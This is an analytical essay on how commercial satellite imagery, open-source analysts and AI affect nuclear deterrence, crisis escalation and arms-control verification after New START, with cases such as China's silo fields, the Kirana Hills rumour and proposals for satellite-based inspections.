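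The smallest nuclear powers are under the most pressure to act quickly. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, describes a common worry that they would "go early and go massively" in a crisis to avoid losing their weapons. Richer states have safer options. Press thinks a mix of mobile and hardened weapons can provide a robust deterrent without launch on warning or a major build-up. Such a force can also let leaders wait when warnings are ambiguous.

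### Is China reacting to vulnerability?

China is the most important current test of whether exposure leads to arms racing. For years it kept a small, vulnerable arsenal and said it did not need assured retaliation. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) predicted that China's deployed warheads would increase from about 350 to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. Outside analysts estimated a total of about 600 warheads in 2025.

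Fear of American sensors and accurate missiles is a plausible explanation. China's silos partly fit it, since even empty ones would use up an attacker's warheads. But a government worried mainly about accuracy would have reason to avoid fixed targets. Silos make more sense if China worries that the United States can find its mobile launchers, or if it plans to fire the silo missiles before an attack arrives.

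China might also be adding missiles in response to American missile defences nominally aimed at North Korea, as von Hippel suggested in 2017. In that case, China would need more warheads even if the United States never got better at finding them, because China would expect interceptors to destroy some of the warheads that survived a first strike.

China may also want a larger arsenal to match its wealth and ambitions. Press links China's move towards assured retaliation to its growing power and international activity. This would explain why China tolerated having a vulnerable arsenal for decades and then stopped. A larger arsenal might also discourage American intervention in a regional war, which is a different aim from surviving a surprise attack.

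The available evidence doesn't distinguish well between these explanations, because China would build more warheads under each of them. How China keeps its warheads is somewhat better evidence. If Kristensen is right that most are in storage, Chinese leaders probably don't expect a surprise attack soon, though they could be building the silos because they fear one later.

Open-source discoveries probably did not prompt China to build its silo fields. Construction at Yumen began more than a year before private analysts announced the site. Earlier public reports about China's launchers might have added to its fears, but China had much more reason to worry about American satellites.

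### Could advanced AI end mutual deterrence?

Some writers expect AI to change the balance much more than today's sensors have. Perry World House describes an argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a rival's progress towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could create windows of opportunity for a disarming preventive strike. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could undo mutual deterrence.

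In Pimpale's longer account, the attack takes place in the mid-2030s, and only the United States and China could carry it out. The attacker strikes without warning in peacetime, when the enemy's silos, bombers, garrisoned launchers and docked submarines are all in known places and only a few submarines at sea are hard to find. Missiles fired from close to the coast arrive in under 10 minutes, before leaders can assess the attack and order a response. The attacker relies on missile defences to stop whatever survives, including perhaps 100,000 space-based interceptors that AI-assisted engineering has made affordable.

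Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI would let an attacker prevent nuclear retaliation. An attacker could try to destroy all the weapons, disable the systems that command them, or intercept any missiles fired back. AI could help with each, but Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect defenders to respond, often with cheap measures such as decoys. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, so knowing their location wouldn't help an attacker much. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the country, so cutting off London might not prevent retaliation.

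They also emphasise that nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real targets. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's weapons with complete certainty. Even a president who believed it would have to risk the country's survival on an untested plan. That objection would apply even if AI engineers were far better than human ones, though simulations and repeated successes in tracking the enemy's forces might reduce the doubt.

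The two sides disagree most about cost and time. Winter-Levy cites a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale expects AI to cut such costs enormously and estimates that a country with a sufficient lead could be ready in two to five years. His date for AI that can do most programming already looks too late. But an attacker would still have to launch 100,000 interceptors, and its rival would probably notice unless the attacker could disguise them.

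A rival might have time to respond. China seems to have gone from breaking ground at Yumen to loading missiles into many of its new silos in about five years, the upper end of Pimpale's estimate. Rivals could also turn to weapons that missile defences don't stop, such as Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo.

Winter-Levy does see a danger if AI progresses faster than states can adapt. He is particularly concerned about software that gets more out of data a government already collects, because a rival might not know it exists, whereas new satellites or seabed sensors are easier to notice. An undetected improvement in software could open a window of vulnerability, and even suspecting one could prompt the precautions Press describes. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive, but with a costly arms race and more risk of accidents.

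### What open sources add

Most of this argument concerns the United States, which already has better sensors than any private analyst. In Pimpale's peacetime scenario, public images could supply much of the target list, including silos, ports and garrisons, but the only countries he considers capable of the attack could make that list themselves. Open sources contribute least on submarines at sea and missile defence, which are the parts those countries would struggle with.

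Open data could help a poorer nuclear state more than a richer one, but rarely enough to disarm a rival whose launchers have dispersed. Suppose purchased images raised the poorer state's chance of destroying each of 20 launchers from 10 to 40 percent. Its chance of destroying all 20 would still be only about one in 90 million. For a one-in-ten chance of destroying them all, it would need an 89 percent chance of destroying each one.

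The result is very different if all 20 launchers are still at five known bases. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of destroying each base would have a 59 percent chance of destroying the whole force. Open sources are good at finding bases, so they could matter most to a weaker state in this case. But the rival's own spies may have found the bases years earlier, and the owner can greatly reduce the danger by keeping some launchers elsewhere.

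A weaker state might also get help from a stronger one. Russia reportedly gave Iran the locations of American forces in 2026, and a major power could do the same for one side in a confrontation between smaller nuclear states. Those states therefore can't judge their safety just by counting each other's satellites. Most of this intelligence would not be open-source, but a government could pass some of it through a commercial company and deny responsibility.

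Open-source intelligence may have its largest effect on leaders' confidence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* examines how beliefs about AI, as well as its actual performance, affect the risks governments will take in bringing it into their nuclear forces.

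If a student with commercial images can find a missile garrison, a superpower has probably found it too, so leaders can use published discoveries to estimate the least their enemies know. Leaders who had trusted their concealment would learn more from this than those who already assumed the site was known. They might move the missiles to protect them, or put them on higher alert, which could make everyone less safe. An exaggerated claim could have the same effect as a true one, though leaders can check whether their launchers are at the published coordinates.

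## When private analysts reveal secrets during a crisis

A published image can make a crisis more dangerous even if it doesn't make any weapon easier to destroy. Rival governments sometimes both keep quiet about a hostile act because their citizens would demand a response if they knew about it. If an analyst posts a picture of the act, the governments can lose the option of keeping quiet.

### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

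Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones in the Korean War. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) cites estimates in American intelligence memos from late 1951 and early 1952 that as many as 30,000 Russians were in the war, flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat. Moscow hid its role, and Washington kept the secret for about half a century.

The political scientist Austin Carson explains this silence in his 2018 book *Secret Wars*, which Winter-Levy was reviewing. Carson thinks leaders who want to keep a war small face two dangers. Hawks at home may push them to answer every provocation, and each side may misread how far the other intends to go. Fighting in secret reduces both, because the public doesn't see the provocation, while the rival sees a state that cares enough to fight but wants to avoid an open clash. Carson borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's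 theatre terms, calling what the public can see "frontstage" and what only the rivals can see "backstage".

The theory correctly accounts for 12 of the 16 interventions in Carson's case studies, according to the political scientist John Schuessler in H-Diplo's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020). But Schuessler finds it unclear why hawks would have enough influence to cause a wider war if everyone agrees that it would be a disaster. Another reviewer, Dan Reiter, points out that some interventions are too big to hide. China could not have rescued North Korea in 1950 with a small secret force, so it intervened openly. Private satellite images therefore threaten the backstage mainly for limited actions, such as a small deployment or a single air strike.

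Even then, the arrangement can survive a public image. Carson argues that an "open secret", which everyone knows about but no government admits, can still help limit a war, because refusing to admit it signals restraint. Both governments could decline to discuss the picture. That works less well against hawks at home, who can now see what happened and ask why their leaders did nothing. Carson expects states to rely more on open secrecy but, as Winter-Levy notes, doesn't explore the consequences.

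Secrecy also gives leaders time. In 1962 the Kennedy administration controlled the photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which helped it keep the first days of the crisis secret during an election campaign, according to Good Authority. Kennedy had about six days to choose a response before he told the public. If today's commercial images had been available, a private analyst might have announced the missiles before Kennedy had decided what to do.

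### Testing how the public reacts

*Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, 2021) used two survey experiments to test whether private images change public opinion. It surveyed 2,067 Americans in January 2020. Lin-Greenberg (2024) describes the experiments in *Information Disclosure*, a set of lecture slides.

In one experiment, respondents read that the president had accused a rival country of speeding up its nuclear weapons work and preparing to test a missile that could hit the United States. The researchers then varied who released satellite images of the rival's facilities (the CIA, Planet or the Brookings Institution think tank) and whether the images confirmed or contradicted the president. They expected confirmation to increase support for the president's policies and contradiction to reduce it. In the other experiment, the images revealed something the government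 had not acknowledged, and the researchers expected this to increase support for more assertive policies.

Commercial images shifted opinion, strengthening or weakening the effect of similar information from the government depending on what they showed. Respondents rated government intelligence as more capable than commercial firms, by 3.77 to 3.29 on a five-point scale, but also as more politicised, by 3.16 to 2.89 on a four-point scale. Think tanks scored about the same as the firms on both measures.

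These results support part of Carson's theory, since they suggest that private images can sway the public opinion he thinks leaders fear. But they don't show that such images always increase support for war. An image that contradicts an alarming claim can reduce the pressure on a leader to act.

The experiments also did not test whether a president would give in to the pressure. Respondents reacted to an invented crisis, without weeks of television coverage or politicians trying to sway them. The sample had too many veterans and too few Hispanic and better-off people to represent the United States, and it included nobody from India, Pakistan or China.

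### A wargame about commercial satellites

In the summer of 2023 the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), an American think tank, ran a wargame about commercial satellites and nuclear-armed states. NPEC's director, Henry Sokolski, describes it in SpaceNews.

The game is set in 2027. A retired Pakistani general gives a terrorist group access to images and communications from Chinese commercial satellites. The group uses these to guide drones to Ambala, an Indian nuclear air base, and destroys several nuclear-capable fighters and command planes. American intelligence and open sources confirm that the Chinese satellites supported the attack.

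Under growing domestic pressure, India shines a laser at the satellite system to blind it and accidentally damages a satellite's optics. China uses lasers to damage one of three satellites that India shares with an American company. The other two stop working as Chinese spacecraft approach them. The American president orders a covert cyberattack that disables a Chinese spacecraft, and China immediately blames Washington. India fires cruise missiles at suspected terrorist sites in Pakistan. The game ends with Pakistan considering retaliation and American forces preparing for a Chinese counterattack in space.

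In NPEC's after-action report, *Commercial Satellite Use Catalyzes Nuclear-Armed States to Combat* (2023), Sokolski concludes that fighting in space can spread to Earth. He proposes that satellite companies vet their customers, as banks do.

The crisis in this game starts because terrorists use images for targeting, and it would have started even if nobody had published any. Publicity matters only later, when open sources help confirm China's role and India's government is under pressure to respond. Carson would expect both sides to keep a cyberattack like this out of public view, but China exposes it at once.

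One game can show that a chain of events is conceivable, but not that it is likely. NPEC's designers wrote the reckless general and the drones into the scenario, so the game can't show how often terrorists would get such access. The players' choices are also weak evidence, because even if only one in five such crises escalated, a single game would have a one-in-five chance of escalating. NPEC also had no matching game without commercial satellites for comparison. CSIS did better with an exercise on surveillance technology and crisis decisions, described in On the Radar's *Under the Nuclear Shadow*. It ran the exercise with different participants on at least five days in 2019 and split them into two groups each time.

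### Mistakes under time pressure

An analyst might mistake a military exercise for preparations to attack. A well-documented case of that exact mistake is hard to find, but analysts worry about similar ones. For *Setting Your Moral Compass* (2022), Melissa Hanham, who studies North Korea's weapons, interviewed 25 open-source analysts and turned their dilemmas into partly fictional case studies. In one, two students notice dark objects on an airstrip in Pyongyang that could be part of a missile launch or just shipping containers. The image has 70-centimetre pixels, so a measured length could be off by 1.4 metres. The American president is reportedly considering a pre-emptive strike, and the students expect other groups to publish within hours.

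An exercise is hard to distinguish from preparations for an attack because the crews do many of the same things. Suppose a country holds 50 exercises for every attack it prepares, and software flags 90 percent of the real preparations but also 10 percent of the exercises. Only about 15 percent of the software's warnings would be right.

Having more analysts also creates more chances for someone to be wrong. If ten groups study the same image and each has an independent 5 percent chance of misreading it, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. The groups that see nothing unusual have little to publish, so the mistaken one may get all the attention. If all ten rely on the same AI model, they may all make the same mistake and seem to confirm one another.

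Private groups have weaker safeguards against such errors than governments do. Zegart's *Understanding Nuclear Threats* (2023) contrasts the mandatory, formal peer review in American intelligence agencies with the voluntary, informal kind outside them, and warns that mistakes can go viral and use up officials' attention. One analyst interviewed for the Stanley Center's *Feeling the Burden* (2022) said that reporters may now want a comment within minutes of an image arriving, whereas analysts used to have days or even months. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, has worked with Hanham on the ethics of open-source analysis.

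### The Kirana Hills rumour

On the afternoon of 11 May 2025, a day after the ceasefire between India and Pakistan, people on social media began claiming that India had struck Kirana Hills during the fighting, according to The Sunday Guardian's *Kirana Hills*. Many people believe that Pakistan stores nuclear warheads in tunnels under these hills, which are near Sargodha air base. The rumour also seemed to explain why Pakistan had reportedly asked India to stop fighting.

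India's air force denied the strike on 12 May, but television channels and WhatsApp groups had already spread the story. Amateur flight trackers then noticed an aircraft in Pakistani airspace that was linked to the US Department of Energy and was of a type that surveys radiation. Business Today's *Boron, Bombs, and Black Hills* describes how online sleuths "drew wild conclusions" from its route. By 13 May a "Radiological Safety Bulletin", supposedly from Pakistan's government, was circulating as proof of a leak. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM found it full of spelling mistakes and inconsistent formatting, and concluded that it was fake. BOOM also traced photographs of supposed American inspectors at the hills to an old Soviet nuclear site in Kazakhstan.

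Some people who spread the story cared little whether it was true. Alt News' *Viral memo confirming radiation leak in Pakistan is fake* lists The Jaipur Dialogues, an Indian outlet with over 459,000 followers on X, among the accounts that shared the bulletin. Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025) reports that on 8 May the outlet had told its followers to amplify any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false".

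According to *Did India Strike Pakistan’s Alleged Nuclear Site Kirana Hills?* (Suryavanshi, 2025), the IAEA said on 14 May that there had been no radiation release. That ruled out a leak but not a strike, since a missile could hit a hillside without releasing radiation.

In July the open-source analyst Damien Symon posted Google Earth images from June that showed what he labelled impact marks on the Kirana Hills, according to Zee News' *Was Kirana Hills targeted?* He thought India might have struck the hills, perhaps as a warning. Business Today's headline about the images (2025) went further and attributed to him the claim that India had struck a "nuclear warheads depot".

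| Claim | Main evidence offered | How well it stands up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiation leaked | A forged bulletin, an aircraft's route and old photographs | The IAEA rejected it |
| India hit the hills | Marks in images taken about a month later | Plausible, but India denies it |
| India hit a warhead store | The site's reputation | Marks on a hillside can't establish it |

If India did fire a warning shot and then deny it, Carson's theory could explain why. Pakistan's leaders would have understood the message, and the denial would have made it easier for them not to respond. Symon's images would then have exposed a backstage signal more than two months after the fighting, when exposure was much less dangerous.

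The rumour seems to have done limited harm, partly because it started after the ceasefire and partly because both governments knew far more than the public about what India had fired and hit. A similar story two days earlier could have increased the pressure on Pakistan to retaliate. It would not have needed AI, since a forged letter and some old photographs were enough to spread this one.

### When exposure helps

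Public images can also make it harder for a government to lie about a war. In 2022 The New York Times used them to rebut Russia's claim that civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, had died after Russian soldiers left, as Koettl recalls in *What U.S. Restrictions on Satellite Imagery Mean for Iran Reporting*. Russia was denying responsibility for past killings, but a similar check could expose a government that invented an attack on its own territory as a pretext for war.

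Jeffrey Lewis, one of the analysts who found the silos at Yumen, has said that people once had to believe what their governments told them, and "That's how we got the Iraq War". But images might not have prevented that war. Analysts can use them to refute claims about things visible from above, such as a destroyed building, but it is much harder to refute a claim that a country has weapons hidden indoors.

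Images found by private analysts sometimes support a government's disputed claim. In March 2026 Iran's envoy to the IAEA said that Natanz had been hit, disputing a comment by the agency's director general. DZRH's *Satellite imagery shows apparent attack on Iranian nuclear site, report says* reports that an Israeli analyst, Ben Tzion Macales, found images that appeared to support the envoy. The images could not show whether American or Israeli forces were responsible.

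Governments can also use private discoveries to discuss what they already know. When private analysts announced China's silo fields, US Strategic Command could confirm them without revealing anything about its own satellites. Good Authority suggests that Washington may have kept quiet until then partly to avoid domestic pressure for a tougher line on China. If so, the analysts also made it harder for Washington to stay silent.

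### Deciding what to publish

In February 2019 an analyst found satellite images suggesting that an Indian missile strike had missed a terrorist camp that India said it had destroyed. The analyst had to consider whether publishing the finding might increase the risk of war with Pakistan, and decided not to publish it, according to the Stanley Center's *Talking with Journalists and Analysts about the Ethics of Open Source*.

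It is hard to say whether that was the right choice. Publishing might have embarrassed India into striking again, but it might also have helped Pakistan's leaders argue that they had little to avenge. Staying silent left a false claim unchallenged, and anyone else with the same images could still have published them.

The Stanley Center interviewed 28 people, and most of the analysts among them used no ethical framework when deciding whether to reveal what they had found. Many responded to a dilemma by checking their work again, but an accurate report can still cause harm. After Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq in 2020, the American government played down the danger to its troops. One analyst had images suggesting that the missiles had hit their targets, but hesitated to say so in case it pushed the president to escalate.

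Hanham's workbook offers a five-step method, adapted from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics:

1. Identify the dilemma.
2. Gather the facts.
3. Weigh the options.
4. Test the choice on colleagues.
5. Act, then learn from the result.

The third step is probably the most useful in a crisis, because instead of publishing everything or nothing, an analyst can wait for another image, leave out some details, or share the finding with a few people first. Hanham did something similar in 2017, when North Korea released photographs of what it said was a warhead. She measured it but kept the measurements to herself, because they might have helped someone design a weapon.

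Hanham later helped to run Open Nuclear Network, which published its *Code of Ethics* in 2020. In *Ethics in the Age of OSINT Innocence*, Hanham and her colleague Jaewoo Shin wrote that they planned to apply it by having colleagues and trusted outsiders challenge findings before publication and by correcting errors quickly and publicly. They also insisted that legal access to information doesn't by itself justify publishing it. In *Navigating Ethical Dilemmas in Open Source Information Analysis* (2022), Laderman, Xu and colleagues proposed a code that official verification bodies could also use.

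These rules can conflict. Analysts who explain their methods make their work easier to check, but they also teach the people they are watching what to hide. Consulting officials can prevent harm, as when an analyst tracking terrorists in Africa agreed not to reveal an American and allied operation. But officials may also ask for silence when publication would do no harm. When another analyst published evidence of undeclared nuclear work in Iran against officials' wishes, inspectors still got access to the site.

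Training in these questions is still new. The Federation of American Scientists' *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts* describes its first course for open-source nuclear analysts, which included ethics and drew more than two dozen people in July 2025. Ashdown (2022), in *Public Open Source Analysis and Intelligence*, sees public analysts' lack of accountability as an important difference between them and government intelligence services. A professional group that breaks its own code of ethics may lose the trust of journalists and funders, but someone posting anonymously has much less to lose. Such codes could therefore prevent some of the hasty mistakes that careful analysts fear, but they would have done little to stop the people who spread the Kirana Hills bulletin.

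## Open monitoring as reassurance and arms control

Watching a rival can also make both sides safer. A government that can't see its opponent's forces may assume the worst and build more weapons than it needs. The United States did this in the 1950s, until satellites showed that its fears were exaggerated. Satellites later let Washington and Moscow check each other's compliance with arms control treaties. The last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces expired on 5 February 2026. A proposal published a few months earlier would again rely on satellites for verification.

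### The missile gap

In the mid-1950s the Soviet Union flew the same aircraft past twice at an air show, which helped convince Washington that it faced a "bomber gap". Fear of a "missile gap" followed. American U-2 spy planes photographed a Soviet missile launch pad in 1957, but to show that there were few others, the United States needed pictures of most of the country.

Those pictures came from Corona, the first American spy satellite program. Its first 13 missions failed, but in 1960 the 14th photographed more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 flights combined, according to Defense One's *Today, Everyone’s a Nuclear Spy* (2019). The resolution was about 13 metres, too coarse to show a missile but fine enough to show a large launch complex. The images showed that the Soviet Union was far behind.

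By June 1964 Corona had photographed all 25 Soviet intercontinental missile complexes. Four years later an American intelligence report could state flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new ones in the past year, according to a history quoted in Morić's slides from Princeton's Program on Science & Global Security. Planners no longer had to prepare for possible hidden complexes. Morić thinks the images also contributed to later cuts in warheads.

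But the Corona images reassured the side that learned it was ahead. Washington told Moscow what it had seen, which probably contributed to Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba. Corona was also a secret state program, so it is evidence that knowing more about a rival helps, but only indirect evidence that publishing the information does.

### How treaties came to depend on satellites

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and SALT I, their first agreements to limit strategic weapons. Each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" of verification. Richard Helms, then director of central intelligence, said that year that photographic satellites were the primary means of verifying SALT. Leaving the term undefined in the treaties protected secret methods and left each side unsure how much the other could see.

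SALT II is the best precedent for an agreement without inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1979, but the US Senate never ratified it because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Both countries still observed its limits until 1986, checking each other with satellites, intercepted signals and agents. They also avoided hiding their forces in ways that would obstruct verification. The treaty limited missile launchers and bombers, which are much easier to see from above than warheads.

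New START, which took effect in 2011, also limited warheads. Each side could have 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, and 1,550 deployed warheads. Satellites couldn't show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, so each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile and counted the bumps in the cover its owner had put over the warheads. But satellites could confirm that a bomber had been scrapped, because its owner had to cut it up and leave the pieces outdoors for at least 60 days.

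Inspections had already stopped when Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. In January 2025 the US State Department still judged with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. So a major state can detect large violations for at least a few years after inspections end. But the United States had secret sensors and a decade of inspection records, and a private group with commercial images could not have made the same judgement about warheads.

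In Morić's account, the superpowers first decided that they wanted arms limits, and satellites then made those limits verifiable. Better images alone would therefore not produce a new treaty.

### Morić's case for accepting visibility

In a 2023 article, *Nuclear Stability in a World with Overhead Transparency*, Morić considered what would happen if satellites watched nuclear forces almost constantly. According to the Princeton slides, he thinks nuclear war is most likely to start through an accident or a misjudgement, so he expects better information to make it less likely. In his view, a state that can see its rival's forces has less reason to imagine a surprise build-up, and the rival has less reason to attempt one because the other side would see it early enough to respond.

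Morić thinks AI may soon be able to locate mobile launchers using years of past data and frequent images taken from several angles and at several wavelengths. He is more pessimistic than MacDonald, who thinks cheap countermeasures would keep launchers safe. But Morić argues that an attacker would also have to destroy all the launchers at the same time, probably with more than one warhead each, along with the silos, bombers, submarines and command posts. He concludes that the United States doesn't have enough weapons to do this, and that any real chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack.

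In *Advances in Earth Observation Capabilities and their Impact on Nuclear Stability*, the abstract of a talk, Moric warns that greater visibility without effective treaties may start a destabilising arms race. He thinks the effect of visibility depends on how governments respond. He expects it to help if they accept being seen and agree on norms that stop visibility from prompting a build-up. It would do harm if an exposed state built more weapons or struck first, or if a stronger state became more willing to fight. A state might also jam or blind its rival's satellites, which could look like preparation for a nuclear attack.

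The argument is weakest in claiming that any chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack, since most nuclear-armed states have wanted much more assurance about their own forces. The claim that an attacker would run out of weapons is more convincing for Russia than for a country with 20 launchers and no missile submarines. Agreeing to a norm would not be enough to make such a country comfortable with being watched. It may first want a larger arsenal, in which case greater visibility would come with the build-up that Morić hopes to avoid.

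### Cooperative technical means

Morić and Korda's *Inspections without Inspectors* (Federation of American Scientists, November 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for replacing inspections. The proposal would keep New START's limits and revive its data exchanges. Besides leaving each other's satellites alone, countries would actively show them their weapons, an approach the paper calls "cooperative technical means". The agreement could be informal, which would avoid a ratification vote and make it easier for China and others to join.

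A remote inspection of a missile silo would work like this:

1. The inspecting country picks a silo and a period when its satellites will pass overhead.
2. The owner opens the silo door, after covering any parts that the agreement doesn't concern.
3. A satellite photographs the inside.
4. Analysts compare the picture with what the owner has declared.

An American Minuteman silo is about 7.6 metres across, or roughly 25 pixels in the sharpest ordinary commercial images. Morić and Korda doubt that this is enough detail to show whether a silo holds a missile. In one commercial picture of a submarine with open hatches, they could not tell whether the tubes held missiles or just protective water seals. Government satellite images show about three times as much detail, as outsiders learned in 2019 when President Trump tweeted a classified picture of a failed Iranian launch. A country could make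 its silos easier to check by painting missiles in distinctive colours, lighting the silos or putting radar reflectors in empty ones.

To let satellites count its warheads, a country would remove a missile's nose cone and expose the re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere. Satellite images can't show whether a re-entry vehicle holds a warhead or is a decoy, so the count gives only a maximum. A treaty could instead use a counting rule that assigns the same number of warheads to every missile of one type. The missiles could then stay covered, but the assigned number can be far from the real one. For example, New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it carried.

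| Weapon | What satellites could check | What would remain uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silos | Their number, and whether an opened one seems to hold a missile | Whether the missile is a dummy |
| Bombers | The number and type parked outside | Aircraft in hangars, and weapons on board |
| Mobile launchers | Those displayed at a base | Those on patrol or hidden |
| Submarines | Those in port, and tubes with open hatches | What the tubes contain at sea |
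| Warheads on missiles | The most a displayed missile could be carrying | Whether each cone is nuclear |
| Warheads in storage | Traffic around the bunkers | How many are inside |

AI would do much of the routine work. At an air base, software would find and count bombers in radar images. When the sky was clear, sharper optical satellite images would show codes painted on the aircraft, and human inspectors would check that each bomber was where its owner had declared it to be.

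Remote inspections disturb a base less than visits do, so countries might allow more of them. Suppose a country has misdeclared one launcher in ten, and a check always detects a false declaration. Eighteen random checks would find at least one violation 85 percent of the time, and 50 checks more than 99 percent of the time. If only one launcher in 100 is misdeclared, 50 checks would find a violation just 39 percent of the time. Random checks are therefore much better at catching large-scale cheating, which matters most for the nuclear balance.

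### Warheads in storage

New START did not limit warheads in storage or on shorter-range weapons. Morić and Korda cite estimates that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 warheads for shorter-range weapons and the United States has about 200. Under their plan, each country would declare its storage sites and stop undisclosed movement of large vehicles there.

Satellites don't watch these sites continuously, so the plan relies on traces that last until the next pass. Guards could cover the access roads with compacted sand or lay metal chains across them. A truck would disturb the sand or shift the chains, and coherent change detection would reveal the disturbance by comparing two radar images. Concrete blocks in front of the bunker doors would slow any attempt to remove anything from the bunkers, because moving the blocks would take heavy equipment that satellites could see.

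AI would flag unusual changes, and people would interpret them. If software checked 50 sites once a day with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it would raise about 180 false alarms a year. A small team could review them all, but a government that accused its rival after each one would soon wreck the agreement. Morić and Korda propose that a joint commission handle disputes, as one did under New START.

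These measures could show that a bunker's door had probably stayed shut, but not what was behind it. Morić and Korda accept that a country could move a few warheads unnoticed. Their approach would also require inspectors to visit at least once, to confirm that sites declared free of nuclear weapons are. After that, satellites could monitor the sites for new construction or large deliveries.

The system would also miss much of the fastest kind of build-up, which is adding warheads to existing missiles. Both countries have missiles that can carry more warheads than they now do, and Morić and Korda warn that deployed arsenals might double within a few years. Adding the warheads requires no new silos. Satellites might spot the crane and support vehicles, but crews use similar equipment for maintenance. The nose-cone displays are meant to close this gap, but they work only while the owner cooperates.

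Morić and Korda argue that a refusal to cooperate would itself be a warning sign. New START fits this argument poorly, because Russia stopped cooperating in 2023 and American officials found no large-scale violation two years later. A government may refuse because it is cheating or because it is angry about something else.

### What Washington and Moscow have done since

In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Trump rejected the offer and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that included China. Two days after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six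 months while the two sides talked.

Those talks do not seem to have produced results. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said Washington had confirmed it was ready to add stored warheads to its forces and convert some aircraft back to nuclear use, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. He acknowledged that Washington had not announced an increase. In August the newspaper Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

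On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two countries make deep cuts first, which may leave a small opening for limits. But China has less reason to accept limits because it has over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

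By early December there were still no negotiations, and no new verification arrangement had replaced New START's. The United States and Russia can still watch each other with their own satellites, but they no longer have a treaty right to do so without interference. Some American analysts think little has been lost. The National Institute for Public Policy calls the idea of achieving stability and transparency through arms control "a chimera", because Russia and China want to overturn the American-led order that Washington's idea of stability supports. This is a serious objection to any plan that depends on opening silo doors, but a weaker one to a promise not to blind satellites, which the superpowers kept through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

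### Counting without locating

A country that displays its launchers to prove how many it has may also help an enemy locate and target them. For mobile launchers, Morić and Korda propose marking them and displaying them at their bases, then letting crews cover or remove the markings before going on patrol. The inspecting country can count the launchers at the base that day without learning where they go next.

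As Li's formula showed, a launcher's displayed location loses most of its value to an attacker within an hour after the launcher drives away. The danger is greatest during the display. If a country with 90 launchers at ten bases displayed them all at once, an attacker striking then could destroy the whole force with a few warheads per base.

Displaying one base at a time would avoid this but make cheating easier, because crews could move undeclared launchers away from whichever base was next. New START had a similar problem. Russia had an hour to lock down a base after an inspection was announced, and American inspectors saw that this was often long enough to drive launchers out.

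Counting mobile launchers at the factory is safer because the total doesn't reveal where any launcher is now. Countries build them in a few well-known assembly buildings, and New START required Russia to report each new launcher that left. Inspectors who know the starting number can add the launchers that leave the factory and subtract those destroyed in view of satellites. This would work better for Russia, which declared its launchers for years, than for China, which has never published a starting number.

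Inspecting a silo reveals only whether it holds a missile. That matters if the owner hides its missiles by moving them among a larger number of shelters, one of nine options for protecting American missiles that the Congressional Research Service (1981) discussed. The MX plan would have given each of 200 missiles its own group of 23 shelters. If the owner opened all 23 shelters in a group at once, a satellite could confirm that they held one missile, and crews could then close the doors and move it. Opening one group at a time would keep the other 199 missiles hidden.

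Random checks could do something similar for China's 320 new silos. Suppose China declared that 100 were loaded, and inspectors chose 30 to open. They would expect to find about 9 missiles if China was telling the truth and about 19 if 200 silos were loaded, a difference large enough to notice. An attacker would learn that about 21 silos were empty and, at two warheads per silo, would need 42 fewer warheads. If inspectors opened all 320, the attacker would need 440 fewer. But the results of repeated checks would add up, so China would have to move missiles between silos from time to time. This would be slow, since loading one large Russian missile took about 12 hours.

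Submarines are the easiest case, because a navy can display them in port without revealing where they patrol. Morić and Korda propose that countries with underground submarine bases give notice and show each submarine to satellites before it leaves. This seems unwise, because it would help an adversary waiting outside the port to find the submarine. Showing it on its return would give the same count.

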